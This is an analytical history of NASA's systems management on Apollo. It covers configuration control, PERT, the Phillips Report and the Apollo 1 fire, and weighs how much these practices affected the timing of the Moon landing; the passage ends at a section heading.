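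On 1 November 1963, NASA put the Huntsville, Houston and Florida centers under Mueller, whose office already controlled Apollo's budget. He could now settle disputes among the centers. NASA had taken a step in this direction before he arrived, when Holmes became Seamans's deputy for the same centers in October 1962. Huntsville continued to lead the technical work on the rocket, and Houston the work on the spacecraft.

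According to Levine, Webb later complained that Mueller and the heads of the other program offices worked in isolation and built up their own support staffs instead of using NASA's central ones. That was probably wasteful for the agency, but it meant Apollo's managers did not have to compete with other programs for help.

Von Braun had reorganized Marshall two days before Mueller started work. Until then, he and his laboratory chiefs had made most technical decisions together, and the office that managed the Saturn rockets had only 154 people, according to Bilstein (1974), in *The Saturn Management Concept*. That arrangement suited a rocket whose first stage Marshall built itself, but contractors across the country built the Saturn V. Von Braun therefore divided the center into two halves, one for the laboratories and one for managing contractors. The second half had separate program offices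 for the Saturn I and IB, the Saturn V, and the engines.

### Five boxes, repeated

Mueller thought the centers were too independent and told headquarters too little. He divided the Apollo program office into five parts and had each center's program offices copy the arrangement. NASA staff called the parts "GEM boxes", after his initials.

| Box | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Program control | budgets, schedules, contracts, logistics, configuration management |
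| Systems engineering | mission descriptions and specifications for the system as a whole |
| Test | test plans, standards and checkout requirements |
| Reliability and quality | quality standards, statistics and failure reports |
| Flight operations | readiness of the hardware for crewed flight |

The Apollo program office in Washington had five divisions, and the program offices under it in Huntsville, Houston and Florida each had matching ones. Formal orders went from Mueller to a center director and then to the program manager. Everyday information went directly between matching divisions, so a test manager in Huntsville could call the test manager in Washington without going through von Braun.

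In Rudolph's Saturn V office, each of the five boxes also covered all the hardware. Rudolph had a manager for each stage and gave the box managers the same authority as the stage managers. A late test of the S-II therefore concerned both the S-II manager and the test manager. Bilstein reports that other program offices gave the hardware managers more power, but Rudolph's staff thought that stage managers could be parochial. Rudolph got two views of the same work, which could conflict. Before the S-II's worst troubles, its project manager reported adequate progress while the program control office saw signs of danger.

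At the lowest level of the program organization, Marshall kept a resident manager at each contractor's plant, with a small technical and contracting staff. Within set limits, the resident manager could make decisions for NASA on the spot. Houston had similar offices at the spacecraft factories. Houston also borrowed 40 to 50 engineers from its technical departments and made each responsible for one subsystem, from early design to flight.

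### Phillips and his officers

Mueller first asked the Air Force for Phillips as his program controller. According to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Gen. Samuel C. Phillips*, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile development, agreed on the condition that Phillips direct Apollo instead. Phillips started in January 1964. Landis writes in *50 years after the Eagle landed* that Phillips began as deputy director and became director nine months later.

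Phillips admired NASA's engineers but thought the agency had "almost no management capability nor experience in planning and managing large programs". In his first month he asked Schriever for more officers. Schriever wanted a detailed request, so Phillips listed 55 posts, mostly in program control and configuration management. The transfer became known as Project 55. Some Air Force officers were already working at NASA before then. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) puts their number at 77 in about 1961.

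According to the same article, the Air Force originally wanted this kind of management to save time on approvals. In 1955 its missile projects needed separate clearances from five assistant secretaries of defense and the Bureau of the Budget. Approval for new factory equipment normally took two or three months, and funding for new buildings took at least 18. A committee that included Schriever replaced the separate clearances with a single review of one yearly plan. This saved time by removing approvals, whereas configuration management, which Phillips also brought to Apollo, added them.

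*The Program Management Concept* calls Phillips's office "omnipotent" and lists engineering, procurement, testing, manufacturing, logistics and training among its areas of control. One office controlled all of these because cost, schedule and reliability depend on one another. Kennedy had fixed the date and NASA would not give up reliability, so managers had to let the cost rise.

"Omnipotent" overstates what happened in Huntsville. In 1964 von Braun and Rees assured headquarters that the project managers were in charge and that the laboratories only advised them. A senior Saturn V manager wrote in the margin of the minutes, "Wouldn't it be good if this were so!" Several months passed before von Braun gave the program offices explicit authority over the laboratories.

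Three companies also helped Phillips. Bellcomm, the AT&T company that had backed the switch to the Saturn IB, did engineering studies and wrote technical evaluations. Boeing checked how the parts of the program fitted together. General Electric worked on reliability, data systems and general engineering. Its contract eventually called for almost a thousand people, more than half of them near the launch site, where they designed and assembled equipment for testing the spacecraft and rockets. The centers did not want a headquarters contractor giving them orders. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, Houston's Apollo manager warned General Electric in capital letters to do nothing without a work order that his office had approved.

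### Fixing the design

NASA published Phillips's 329-page configuration management manual, NPC 500-1, in May 1964. Phillips based it on Air Force procedures. The centers already had part of the system, because in February 1963 they had agreed to collect the documents describing how their hardware fitted together. Kennedy Space Center found the manual hard to apply to a program already under way, and according to *Moonport* the center did not announce plans to apply it until September 1965.

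NASA first had to divide Apollo into items it could track. Under the 1970 revision, each was called a contract end item, a product that the government would formally accept from a contractor. A contractor normally chose the largest assembly it built in its plant, which kept the number of items down. Contractors had to keep their own records of the parts inside, so NASA could control a whole stage without approving every part.

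Each item then passed through three baselines. The first defined what the program as a whole had to do, the second what the item had to do, and the third how the contractor would build it. NASA froze different parts of Apollo on different dates because some stages and modules were much further along than others.

A series of reviews moved an item from one state to the next. The table gives them in their usual order.

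| Review | What NASA examined | What it froze or released |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | the basic design, compared with the requirements | released the contractor to do detailed design |
| Critical design review | the detailed drawings | froze the drawings and put later changes under formal control |
| First article configuration inspection | a finished item, compared with its drawings | froze the product baseline for later copies |
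| Acceptance review | the finished item and its factory test results | released the item for shipment |
| Design certification review | the maturity of the rocket, spacecraft, launch site and control network | released a new configuration to carry a crew |
| Flight readiness review | one particular vehicle and its unfinished work | released that vehicle for launch |

One spacecraft could go through several critical design reviews because its subsystems were ready at different times. Mueller and the three center directors carried out the design certification review, and their board cleared the Saturn V for a crew in September 1968.

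NASA used the first article inspection to show that a contractor had built an item according to its drawings, and to record any differences between that item and the one that had gone through qualification tests. The inspection did not show that the item would work. It mattered because a test on one S-IVB is good evidence about the next only if the two are built alike, and all-up testing relied heavily on such evidence from ground tests.

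Control became stricter as launch approached. Once a vehicle had passed its flight readiness test in Florida, the launch crew needed permission from Houston or Huntsville even to replace a failed part.

### Who could change it

Contractors could make minor changes themselves, under procedures that NASA had approved. More serious changes, known as Class I, went to a configuration control board. Control had six levels, from the contractors up to Phillips's board in Washington, and each level had rules about which proposals to send higher. Even MIT, which designed Apollo's guidance system, had a board to control its technical documents.

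Phillips's board, Level I, had to approve any change that would:

- alter the Apollo program specification
- move a launch date or a major milestone
- change the number of vehicles or other major items
- cost enough to need headquarters approval
- affect certain hardware already at the launch site.

Each center had a Level II board and others below it, so most proposals never reached Washington. Boards at every level were to keep changes to a minimum and approve them mainly for safety or to meet an official performance requirement, though they also seriously considered changes that promised large savings.

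The boards still approved many changes. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, Low lists controlling spacecraft changes among Houston's main tasks. By NASA's count, his spacecraft board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341, or 79 percent. That is about 19 proposals per meeting and 12 approvals a week while NASA was trying to finish the spacecraft. Other reviewers had already looked at the proposals, so the high approval rate doesn't mean that the board was lenient.

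Parts made by different organisations also needed an interface control document, an agreement that recorded details such as where the S-IVB's connectors were and what signals they carried. Neither side could change it alone. Level A documents covered interfaces between two centers, and Level B documents covered those within one center. Eight panels of members from the centers worked out the technical details for subjects such as electrical systems and crew safety. If a panel could not agree, a review board under the Apollo program director decided. Huntsville kept the approved documents in a central repository, and NASA's *Apollo inter-Center ICD Management Procedure* sets out how the centers could revise them.

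By 1970 the rules also covered computer programs. NASA explained that software needed different treatment because it was easy to copy and most of its cost lay in design and testing. Engineers could not tell whether a program worked by inspecting its punched cards, so they had to run it under realistic conditions. Software also changed more often than hardware, partly because designers planned to solve later problems by altering the program instead of the machine.

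### Following one change

The surviving accounts describe the procedure but don't trace any single change from start to finish, so the example below is hypothetical. It follows the procedures described in the 1970 manual, *Moonport* and Bilstein.

1. In a vibration test at Douglas, a bracket that holds an electrical connector on the S-IVB cracks. The engineers want to move the connector 20 centimetres. A cable from the launch tower plugs into it.
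2. Douglas writes an engineering change proposal. It gives the reason, the new design, the cost, the delay and the stages affected. The interface document shows that the launch tower is involved, so Douglas warns Huntsville and Florida.
3. Marshall's S-IVB board can't approve the proposal alone because another center's equipment is affected. The Huntsville laboratories check the design, and the electrical panel takes up the interface.
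4. In Florida, a change board sends a "request for impact" around the center. The tower engineers reply that their cable is too short. They give the cost of a longer one and the date by which they need it.
5. The panel agrees on the new position, and the boards in Huntsville and Florida approve a revision to the interface document. If the work would delay a launch, Phillips's board must approve it too.
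6. Marshall's board issues a directive that covers stages in production, stages already delivered, spare parts and manuals. A contracting officer then authorises Douglas to do the work. Kennedy orders the new cable.
7. Douglas moves the connector, and inspectors confirm that it matches the new drawing. For every stage, the records show when Douglas planned to make the change and when it did so.

The last step is configuration accounting, which records whether each change the board approved has been made to the hardware. Without these records, a manager might assume that every stage had the new connector when two still lacked it. Anyone preparing for the flight readiness review could use them to list the unfinished changes.

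*Race with the Decade* describes a dispute during the work to make the spacecraft less flammable. Houston's materials board questioned how Low had handled some cables. Low replied that senior managers at NASA and North American had already decided the matter, and that the materials board could recommend changes but not approve them. He then required every deviation to go to his own board and then to Phillips in Washington for final review.

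Another change shows what could happen when one of these steps failed. The 1962 specification for the spacecraft's oxygen tanks called for 28-volt heaters. In 1965 North American revised it to allow a 65-volt supply at the launch site, but Beech Aircraft, which made the tanks, did not change the heaters' safety switches to match. Reviewers at NASA, North American and Beech all missed the error. In 1970, one of these switches failed during work on the ground, and the overheating damaged wires inside its tank, which later exploded on Apollo 13.

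### PERT and the monthly reports

PERT is a way of finding the critical path. Planners list events, such as the delivery of an engine, and the tasks that lead from one event to the next. They then estimate how long each task will take. In the original method, they give an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic time and combine them:

expected time = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6

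Suppose an engine will take 12 weeks at best, 13 most likely and 20 at worst. Its expected time is 14 weeks. The tank should take 10 weeks, joining the two takes 3 more, and the test firing takes 2. The critical path runs through the engine and lasts 14 + 3 + 2 = 19 weeks. The tank can be four weeks late without delaying anything. A one-week delay to the engine would delay the firing by a week, so a manager with spare people should put them on the engine.

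These totals tend to be optimistic when many paths meet, as they did for a Saturn V. If the engine and the tank each have an even chance of arriving by a certain date, and their delays are independent, the chance that both arrive by then is one in four.

Marshall's PERT network for the Saturn V tracked about 90,000 events around the country and summarised them in 800 entries on a wall chart. Technicians on factory floors reported their progress, and their firms recorded the reports on computer cards and tapes. In 1964 von Braun called PERT the best source of information on the state of the hardware, although it had missed a parts problem on a test version of the first stage.

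Marshall stopped using the network at about the time of the first Saturn V flight and managed every crewed Saturn V launch without it. Updating the network took many people and a lot of money. Richard Smith, who later ran the Saturn V office, told Bilstein that a network with tens of thousands of events per stage was hard to analyse, usually out of date and "subject to manipulation to avoid exposure of real problems". He still thought it had some value for early planning.

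The chart hung in Rudolph's program control center, a meeting room with displays of schedules, costs and technical performance. Boeing developed the room for Marshall under a 1965 contract, after building similar ones for the Minuteman program. Symbols showed whether work was early, on time or late. Each chart named the person responsible for its data, so someone could telephone that person during a meeting. For a serious problem, a chart also named the manager dealing with it and gave the current status.

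Headquarters, the other centers and the main contractors had similar rooms. A leased telephone line could send about two pages a minute between them, so people in Houston could look at a drawing while someone in Huntsville explained it.

Managers reviewed the program on a regular cycle:

- Every Monday, Rudolph's senior staff received a selection of current charts.
- Every month, Marshall sent a full set to headquarters, and Rudolph reviewed the whole rocket with his project managers. These meetings ran so long that his staff joked about dropping notes from the window that read "Help me—I'm in a Rudolph meeting!"
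- Every month or as needed, Mueller met the center directors. Rees recalled that they asked where the money had gone, which planned tasks were finished, what the main technical problems were and what was wrong with motivation.
- Every quarter, Marshall's managers met those of each contractor.
- Once a year, Webb heard a review of the whole program.

Mueller also brought together the chief executives of the main contractors from time to time. He believed Apollo could not have succeeded without these meetings, because they gave each company's top management a stake in the program.

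### How these methods could save time or lose it

Finding mismatches on paper was the clearest way to save time. In the hypothetical case, without the interface document, the tower engineers might not discover that their cable was too short until the rocket was on the pad.

Regular reports could also give managers earlier warning. A manager who hears in March that a pump due in June will be late has three months to add a shift, find another supplier or rearrange the tests. But the warning is useful only if the people reporting are honest and someone has the authority and money to act. The separate boxes gave managers a second source of information when a stage manager's report was too hopeful.

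The Air Force's original aim was to make decisions faster. Resident managers could answer some questions at the factory, and named contacts kept people from calling the wrong office. Houston and Huntsville now had an obvious place to take their disputes. This saved time only when the person in charge used the authority to settle them, as von Braun's slow settlement with his laboratories shows.

The paperwork took time. According to *Moonport*, another 1964 headquarters instruction required every center to identify, review and approve all the documents it needed to manage Apollo. Each center also had to keep an index of its documents and a list of those it required. Headquarters, the centers and the contractors generated so much paperwork that Rudolph's office tried to limit it, and spent several weeks working out which instructions took precedence. Rees considered configuration control "extremely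 fruitful" for Apollo but warned that it could be prohibitively expensive for a program with less money. The 1970 manual cut the detailed requirements to a minimum, which suggests that NASA had found some of the 1964 requirements unnecessary.

People also had to wait for approvals. By 1968 Kennedy Space Center had a worrying backlog of interface documents awaiting approval. In May, Boeing found that the documents contained irrelevant material and that the complicated processing wasted time. The center spent the next six months overhauling its procedures, and cleared the backlog before Apollo 7 flew in October.

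This waiting delayed the landing only if it held up work on the critical path. Suppose that 100 changes each wait a week for approval, and that five of them are on the critical path, with their delays following one another. The reviews then add five weeks to the schedule. They still save time overall if they prevent two mismatches that would each have held up the launch for three weeks. If 20 of the changes are on the critical path, the reviews have to prevent seven such mismatches to save time.

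## Did systems management save time?

NASA ran Apollo only once, so nobody can compare it with an Apollo managed some other way. The evidence comes instead from historians' comparisons with other large projects and from interviews with Apollo's managers. It suggests that systems management helped the hardware fit together and gave managers warning of delays, sometimes more than a year ahead. There is much less evidence that these warnings led to earlier flights. The fire of January 1967 also exposed serious gaps in the records that the system depended on.

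### Johnson's case for the methods

In *The Secret of Apollo*, Stephen Johnson argues that engineers and managers developed these methods in response to problems on earlier projects. One of his cases, which NASA's *ASK Bookshelf* summarises, is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose engineers repeatedly met technical problems that they could solve only by reorganising their work. The laboratory learned from mistakes on the Ranger and Surveyor Moon probes that it needed stronger project management, better control of changes and staged design freezes.

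Johnson also looks at Europe, where the European Space Vehicle Launcher Development Organization (ELDO) tried to build a rocket with British, French and German contractors. According to Lichtgarn, ELDO had half a dozen failures at the interfaces between parts because the countries and their contractors communicated badly. Another European organization borrowed NASA's methods and built a series of successful satellites. ELDO's failures are good evidence that weak control of interfaces can ruin a rocket, but weaker evidence for the rest of NASA's system, because ELDO also had to satisfy several governments and a scientific satellite is easier to build than a large rocket.

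Johnson mainly argues that systems management made complex projects predictable and successful. This does not mean it made them faster, since knowing that a stage will be nine months late does not shorten the delay.

Von Braun had a way to get early warnings that took less work. Every week, people two levels below him each sent him a page on their progress and problems, and the managers in between could not edit it. He wrote comments in the margins and sent copies of all the pages to everyone. Anyone at Marshall who found a problem had to solve it, find someone who could, or report it, even if it lay outside their job. These practices suited a center where people knew one another, but they would have been hard to extend to thousands of contractors. After Mueller and Phillips brought in configuration management, von Braun asked for "a little more flexibility".

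### What Apollo's managers remembered

*Managing the Moon Program* (NASA, 1999) is the transcript of a July 1989 meeting in Houston where six Apollo managers discussed how they had run the program. Mueller said strict control of interfaces meant that hardware almost always fitted together when it reached Florida. He had no doubt that NASA could have reached the Moon eventually, but he thought doing it within the decade had taken both the Air Force's management experience and the skills of the older NASA centers.

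Owen Morris, chief engineer and later manager of the lunar module, said he had known almost everyone on earlier projects, but Apollo involved tens of thousands of people. Because most organizations copied Mueller's five boxes, he said, he could call the matching office in any of them and reach someone with the same responsibility, even if they had never met.

The group gave other explanations too. Bill Tindall, who planned missions, praised NASA for giving hard jobs to young people and letting them work out how to do them. Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations, said the average age in his organization was 26 in 1969. He also stressed that people freely admitted their mistakes. Max Faget, the head of engineering in Houston, credited NASA's own laboratories, which developed back-ups for some of the contractors' systems. When a system fell behind, NASA quite often had the contractor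 switch to the company with the back-up.

All six men had helped run a famous success and were speaking 20 years after it. None estimated how many months any method saved. Morris is perhaps the most useful witness for systems management, because the methods were not his and he also described where they failed.

### PERT and the Polaris missile

The Navy developed PERT in the 1950s for Polaris, its submarine-launched missile. According to *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, managers were supposed to use it to judge progress, check whether schedules were valid and see how a proposed change would affect the schedule. But Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, concluded that PERT was as much a way to protect the program from outsiders as an effective management tool.

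Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist, asked people on the Navy's Polaris program who used PERT's data, and Laufer and Russell (2014) quote the answers. None of the contractors' executives had used it, and many thought the Navy's technical officers had. The officers thought the program evaluators had used it. The evaluators named the Navy's representatives at the factories, who thought someone else must have used it.

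PERT was still good publicity. When the Navy launched the first Polaris in 1960, the press gave PERT almost as much coverage as the launch, and by 1964 there were nearly 1,000 books and articles about it. Sapolsky writes that the technical managers stopped resisting PERT once they realised the admiral in charge wanted "the facade, not the substance".

Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, supports Sapolsky's account and complains that project management researchers have ignored it. He accepts that planning charts can win trust and make the future seem more predictable, and that they can also help people coordinate. Chao (2026), in the student paper *PERT and the Polaris Missile Program in the 1950s*, takes the opposite view, that PERT sped up Polaris. To support that claim against the evidence from Sapolsky's interviews, someone would need to identify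 decisions that Navy managers would not have made without PERT.

PERT could have saved time even if nobody used its data. Sapolsky credits the Polaris office with winning the money and priority it wanted and keeping auditors from interfering. The Air Force had sped up its own missile development in 1955 by getting rid of separate approvals, and the Navy's impressive charts may have had a similar effect.

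Sapolsky's finding fits Marshall's experience, since Marshall also found its PERT network hard to use and stopped updating it. But the finding is little evidence about the rest of systems management, because a chart can impress visitors even if it is wrong, while an error in an interface document results in a problem such as a cable that is too short.

Laufer and Russell also quote the management writer R. Stout, who warned that people had assumed PERT helped Polaris because Polaris used it and succeeded. The same mistake is easy to make about configuration management and Apollo.

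### Trying several designs at once

Lenfle and Loch (2010), in *Lost Roots*, argue that the projects usually credited with founding project management worked quite differently from the approach managers now teach. In that approach, managers define the goal and the system at the start, then move through fixed phases with a decision at the end of each. The Manhattan Project and the first ballistic missiles began with goals that nobody knew how to reach. Their managers tried several solutions in parallel, kept the best and changed it as they learned. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Lloyd (2013) in *Lost Roots of Project Management*, names the Atlas and Polaris missiles as examples.

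Lenfle and Loch credit this approach with making very difficult projects succeed, and speed is not their main point. But parallel trials can also save time. Suppose that each attempt at a design takes a year and has an even chance of working. Trying one design at a time takes two years on average. Trying two independent designs each year raises the yearly chance of success to 75 percent and cuts the average time to 16 months, but the project pays for an average of 2.7 attempts instead of two.

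The cost of developing several designs in parallel is easiest to justify when nobody can predict which one will work. *The Strategy of Parallel Approaches in Projects with Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) uses the Manhattan Project to make this point. Once engineers know which design works, developing more alternatives mostly wastes money.

According to Lenfle and Loch, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's reforms in the 1960s moved the emphasis from experiment to control, and the Defense Department and NASA wrote the new approach into their rules. Apollo used both experiment and control. Rocketdyne tried 14 injector designs before it got the F-1 to burn steadily, and Houston's laboratories paid for back-up systems. Phillips's rules applied most strictly after engineers had chosen a design and finished the drawings. Lenfle and Loch's argument is therefore a good reason not to freeze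 a design before anyone knows that it will work, but it doesn't justify poor design records or unannounced changes.

### Starting production before the tests finish

General Schriever used concurrency in the Air Force's missile programs, starting later phases of a project before earlier ones were finished. Lichtgarn writes that numerous rocket failures discredited the idea, and that von Braun preferred to learn from each launch before building the next rocket. But the Air Force approved Minuteman for production 11 months before its first flight and still got a working missile quickly. Lichtgarn doesn't count the concurrent programs that finished early or late, so her examples can't show whether concurrency usually saves time. A fair test would compare delays across many weapons programs with different amounts of overlap between phases.

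Suppose a factory starts production six months before the tests end, and there is an even chance that the tests will reveal a serious fault. If they find none, the first unit is ready six months earlier, but otherwise workers have to take apart what they have built. On average, starting early still saves time unless this extra work takes more than 12 months, although even much less extra work may waste a lot of money.

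North American's work on the S-II shows how the overlap can go wrong. It delivered a test stage late, with about 21,000 hours of work unfinished. By December 1965 the unfinished work had grown to more than 50,000 hours, roughly what 25 people do in a year. Engineers had planned to fire the stage in January 1966, but Mueller now expected the firing in March or April. North American had already based the first flight stage on the same engineering. Mueller feared that the firing would lead to many changes in that stage too and delay the first Saturn V.

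### Phillips at North American

Mueller had sent Phillips to find out why North American, which built both the S-II and the command and service modules, was late on both. Phillips's team worked from 22 November to 6 December 1965. He presented its findings to the company on 19 December and sent its president, Lee Atwood, a set of notes. These notes, now known as Phillips (1965), in *Phillips Report*, describe a company that had missed most of its commitments:

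- Deliveries of the first two S-II flight stages had slipped by more than a year, and S-II manufacturing was at least five months behind.
- North American had changed its S-II manufacturing plan five times in three months, and its cost estimate for ten stages had more than tripled.
- The first spacecraft meant to carry a crew had also slipped by more than a year, even though NASA had cut seven other spacecraft and test articles from the program.
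- Each program manager directly controlled less than half of the labour on his program.
- Engineers were not following the configuration management procedures that the company had agreed with NASA.

According to Apollo Explorer, a website that reproduces NASA's chronology, North American planned in August 1965 to send design changes through a board with more senior managers on it. NASA's manual was by then more than a year old.

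Another finding in the notes, "Plans are changed to reflect performance," helps explain why reports can give no warning of delays. If a manager moves the deadline whenever the work is late, the chart shows everything on time.

As well as more control, Phillips wanted simpler management systems and a way to bypass normal procedures for problems that were holding up the program, with the paperwork completed afterwards. He also thought that the division had too many people and could do better with fewer. He had brought configuration management to Apollo, but he evidently knew that it could slow down urgent work.

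Mueller added a harsher letter of his own. North American had spent four and a half years and more than half a billion dollars on the S-II without firing a stage with working flight systems. The table compares Mueller's expectations with what happened. Block II was the version of the spacecraft designed for lunar missions.

| Flight | Earlier plan | Mueller's view in December 1965 | What happened |
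|---|---|---|---|
| First Saturn IB | November 1965 | probably February or March 1966 | 26 February 1966 |
| First crew | October 1966 | doubtful | February 1967 planned before the fire, October 1968 after it |
| First Saturn V | January 1967 | probably three to nine months late, because of the S-II | ten months late, seven of them because of the S-II |
| First Block II spacecraft | April 1967, then July 1967 | likely to slip again | October 1968 |

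Mueller warned of a delay to the first Saturn V 23 months before its launch, and the S-II's share of the delay fell within the range he had predicted. But his warning did not prevent the delay. Mueller had discussed danger signs with Atwood as early as autumn 1964, and he later regretted not pressing harder, perhaps by moving the S-II to another part of the company.

The review may have kept the delay from growing, but nobody knows how late the S-II would have been without it. NASA officials later told a congressional committee that North American had responded to the recommendations. In its report, the committee praised the review but found it unclear why the NASA centers had let things get so bad before acting. Webb apparently did not learn of the notes until after the fire.

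### The fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside command module 012, on top of an unfuelled Saturn IB. The cabin contained pure oxygen at about 16.7 pounds per square inch, more than three times the pressure planned for flight. A fire started, probably from an electrical arc near the floor. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after White's heart rate and breathing first changed sharply. Even under ideal conditions, the crew needed at least 60 seconds to get out, and the pressure kept the inner hatch shut. All three died from inhaling toxic gases.

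The review board's findings, as Ertel and Newkirk summarise them, show how poorly the records matched the spacecraft. An engineering order is an instruction to change or inspect hardware.

| Point in time | What the board found |
|---|---|
| When North American shipped the spacecraft | nobody knew how many items of work were still open |
| At delivery to NASA | workers had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders |
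| Between delivery and the fire | engineers issued 623 more orders |
| At the time of the fire | 22 recent orders were missing from the configuration records, and workers had not carried out 80 orders |

Some of the open work was normal. Of the 80 unfinished orders, 20 were to be done after the test and four did not affect the configuration. For the other 56, the test requirements did not specify whether they had to be finished first. The test crew had also received 209 pages of revised procedures at 5:30 the evening before, and four more pages on the morning of the test. The board concluded that the revisions did not contribute to the accident, but that people had too little time to learn them.

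On 20 January, North American ordered workers to inspect the foam in parts of the cabin and coat some silicone rubber so that it would meet the flammability requirements. The order was missing from the configuration records, and nobody had carried it out. Investigators thought this material might have fed the fire, but they found no link between any known open work and the spark that started it.

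The worst failure was in the requirements. NASA tested how fast materials burned, but North American's specification required only a spark test, and NASA had not put its stricter rule in the contract. Even NASA's test used oxygen at flight pressure, and the main materials that burned did so more than twice as fast at launch-pad pressure. Investigators identified 2,528 potentially combustible materials that the builders had probably used in the spacecraft, and found no single usable list of them.

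Better configuration management could have exposed the two different rules and got the foam order carried out. But even with perfect records, the cabin would still have been full of flammable material and pure oxygen, and the organizations running the test had not classified it as hazardous.

The board blamed some poor responses to changing requirements on problems in program management and in relations among the centers and with the contractor. Lichtgarn is therefore too generous in writing that the investigators found no flaws in the basic organization of Apollo's management. But the board did not propose a different system. It wanted everyone to understand their responsibilities, and the summary published by NASA shows that it worried people would read its findings as an indictment of the whole program.

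### After the fire

At NASA's 1989 workshop, Morris said that configuration management had been "reasonably good" before the fire, but that people had made many changes to save time and let the paperwork catch up later. They had not reviewed many of the small changes in detail. After the fire, he said, NASA tightened the procedures and the program matured much faster.

Low's board now reviewed spacecraft changes closely. About once a month its members flew from Houston to New York for a day-long meeting with Grumman, then overnight to California for another with North American. A task team under Rees, von Braun's deputy, also worked at North American. Apollo Explorer records that in 1968, after a request from the change board, Rees's team reviewed the equipment for sterilising the crew's drinking water.

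Engineers also did a lot of new testing. *Race with the Decade* reports that a flammability board under Gilruth had completed 38 tests of cabin atmospheres by 7 January 1968, then began another series that mainly used 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen. NASA also improved how it tracked faults. In *Apollo Experience Report*, Adams recalls that many problems were open in 1965 and 1966. By the end of the program, engineers had to analyse every problem and take steps to prevent a recurrence.

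According to the U.S. Senate report on the Apollo 1 fire, NASA had planned to launch the Apollo 1 crew in mid-February 1967. The first crew flew almost 20 months later, on 11 October 1968. Without the fire, a February launch would have been ahead of the official date of April 1967 in Mueller's 1963 schedule, but seven months behind his optimistic date. The planned date looked fairly good just before the fire partly because workers had left so much undone.

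The 20-month figure is a misleading measure of the delay to the landing, because Grissom's crew was to fly an early version of the spacecraft that could not make a lunar mission. NASA had hoped to fly the first Block II spacecraft in July 1967, but it flew 15 months later, on Apollo 7. Mueller already expected some delay to that flight in 1965, so the fire probably delayed Block II by less than 15 months. Work on the rockets and the lunar module also continued after the fire. The Saturn IB from the accident was undamaged, and NASA used it to launch the first lunar module in January 1968.

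Kraft thought the pause helped NASA meet the deadline. Before the fire, people were working so fast that they struggled to apply what they had learned on earlier spacecraft. Afterwards they went back over those lessons and, by his count, fixed 125 other faults. Some of these could have caused another long delay if they had appeared in flight, but no one can say how many would have.

The period after the fire offers the best evidence that systems management prevented delays. Low's board approved about 12 spacecraft changes a week, yet from December 1968 NASA launched Saturn Vs at the pace Mueller had planned. More mature hardware must explain part of the improvement. But the rules had existed since 1964, and Phillips had found North American's engineers ignoring them in 1965. The rules helped NASA much more once people followed them.

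Systems management mainly made delays visible before the Apollo 1 fire, and probably also prevented some afterwards. There is little sign that it sped up designing or building the hardware in either period, except where it helped people settle a dispute sooner or find the right person to call.

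## How much of the eight years was set by management choices?

All-up testing, together with the rule that a crew could fly after two successes, probably brought the landing forward by four to eight months, though the gain may have been close to zero. NASA's choice of lunar orbit rendezvous, more than a year before Mueller arrived, probably saved about as much. More money in the early years might have gained up to a year. None of these choices could have removed most of the 98 months, because the rocket and the two spacecraft each took more than six years to develop.

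### Three published claims

According to the introduction to a reprint of Mueller's memorandum in a NASA documentary history, all-up testing saved "at least several months". The introduction gives no calculation, so readers cannot tell which flights the estimate assumes NASA would otherwise have made.

Bilstein is more specific, but ambiguous. He writes that step-by-step testing would have meant "four separate flights, 12 months extra for preflight preparations" and analysis of the data "for each launch", which could mean 12 extra months in total or 12 for each launch. All-up testing also needed one of the four flights, the complete one, so step-by-step testing adds three. At 12 months each, they would have delayed the landing to July 1972, later than even Disher and Tischler had forecast. Bilstein probably meant 12 months in total, because each extra flight would then take four months, the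 interval in Holmes's plan. That would put the landing in July 1970.

The largest claim comes from *Saturn the Giant*, in which von Braun thought that without all-up testing the landing might have come on the 17th Saturn V instead of the sixth. Eleven more flights, two months apart, would have delayed it until May 1971. Eight of them would have been uncrewed. The other three would have carried crews, since von Braun expected crews to work their way gradually out from Earth orbit. He was conceding a point to Mueller, whose plan von Braun's own staff had fought, so he had less reason than Mueller to exaggerate. But he assumed more uncrewed flights than NASA's schedules had ever allowed for.

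All three claims are based on counting each rocket flight as a delay to the landing, which is correct only if nothing else was late.

### What was the landing waiting for?

To land, NASA needed a Saturn V, a command and service module, a lunar module, a launch site, and people who had practised the mission. It could not begin the last series of flights until the slowest of these was ready:

landing date = latest readiness date + time for the final flights

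The final flights took four and a half months, from the launch of Apollo 9 on 3 March 1969 to the landing on 20 July. The table shows when the hardware was ready. It dates the start of work to when NASA announced the land purchase, approved the rocket or chose the contractor.

| Item | Work began | Ready | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch site | September 1961 | November 1967, first Saturn V launch | 74 |
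| Saturn V | January 1962 | September 1968, cleared for a crew | 80 |
| Command and service modules | November 1961 | October 1968, first crew | 82 |
| Lunar module | November 1962 | March 1969, first crew | 76 |

The lunar module was the last to be ready, about five months after the command and service modules, largely because work on it started almost a year later. Grumman developed it in less time than North American took to develop the command and service modules.

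The lunar module slipped further than the Saturn V. Mueller's schedule of October 1963 had the first lunar module flying on a Saturn IB in July 1966, but it flew in January 1968, 18 months late. The first Saturn V was ten months late. The lunar module for the first crewed test spent nine months in Florida before it flew.

According to *Building Saturn*, the S-II second stage was always behind schedule and "very nearly caused the lunar landing goal to be missed". It delayed the first Saturn V flight, but NASA cleared the whole rocket for a crew in September 1968, more than five months before a crew could test the lunar module. The S-II would have held up the landing only if it had slipped by about another half year, or if the lunar module had been on time.

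The command module's delay after the fire also overlapped with the lunar module's. Without the fire, North American could have finished the command module sooner, but NASA would still have had to wait for the lunar module, unless changes made after the fire delayed that too.

The practice astronauts needed is harder to date. Seamans records that the Gemini program ended in November 1966, and by then astronauts had learned to rendezvous in Earth orbit. They still had to try this near the Moon, which required all the hardware. Apollo 8 let NASA get part of this practice while it waited for the lander, so the five months between October and March were not entirely lost.

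### Moving the first crew to the seventh rocket

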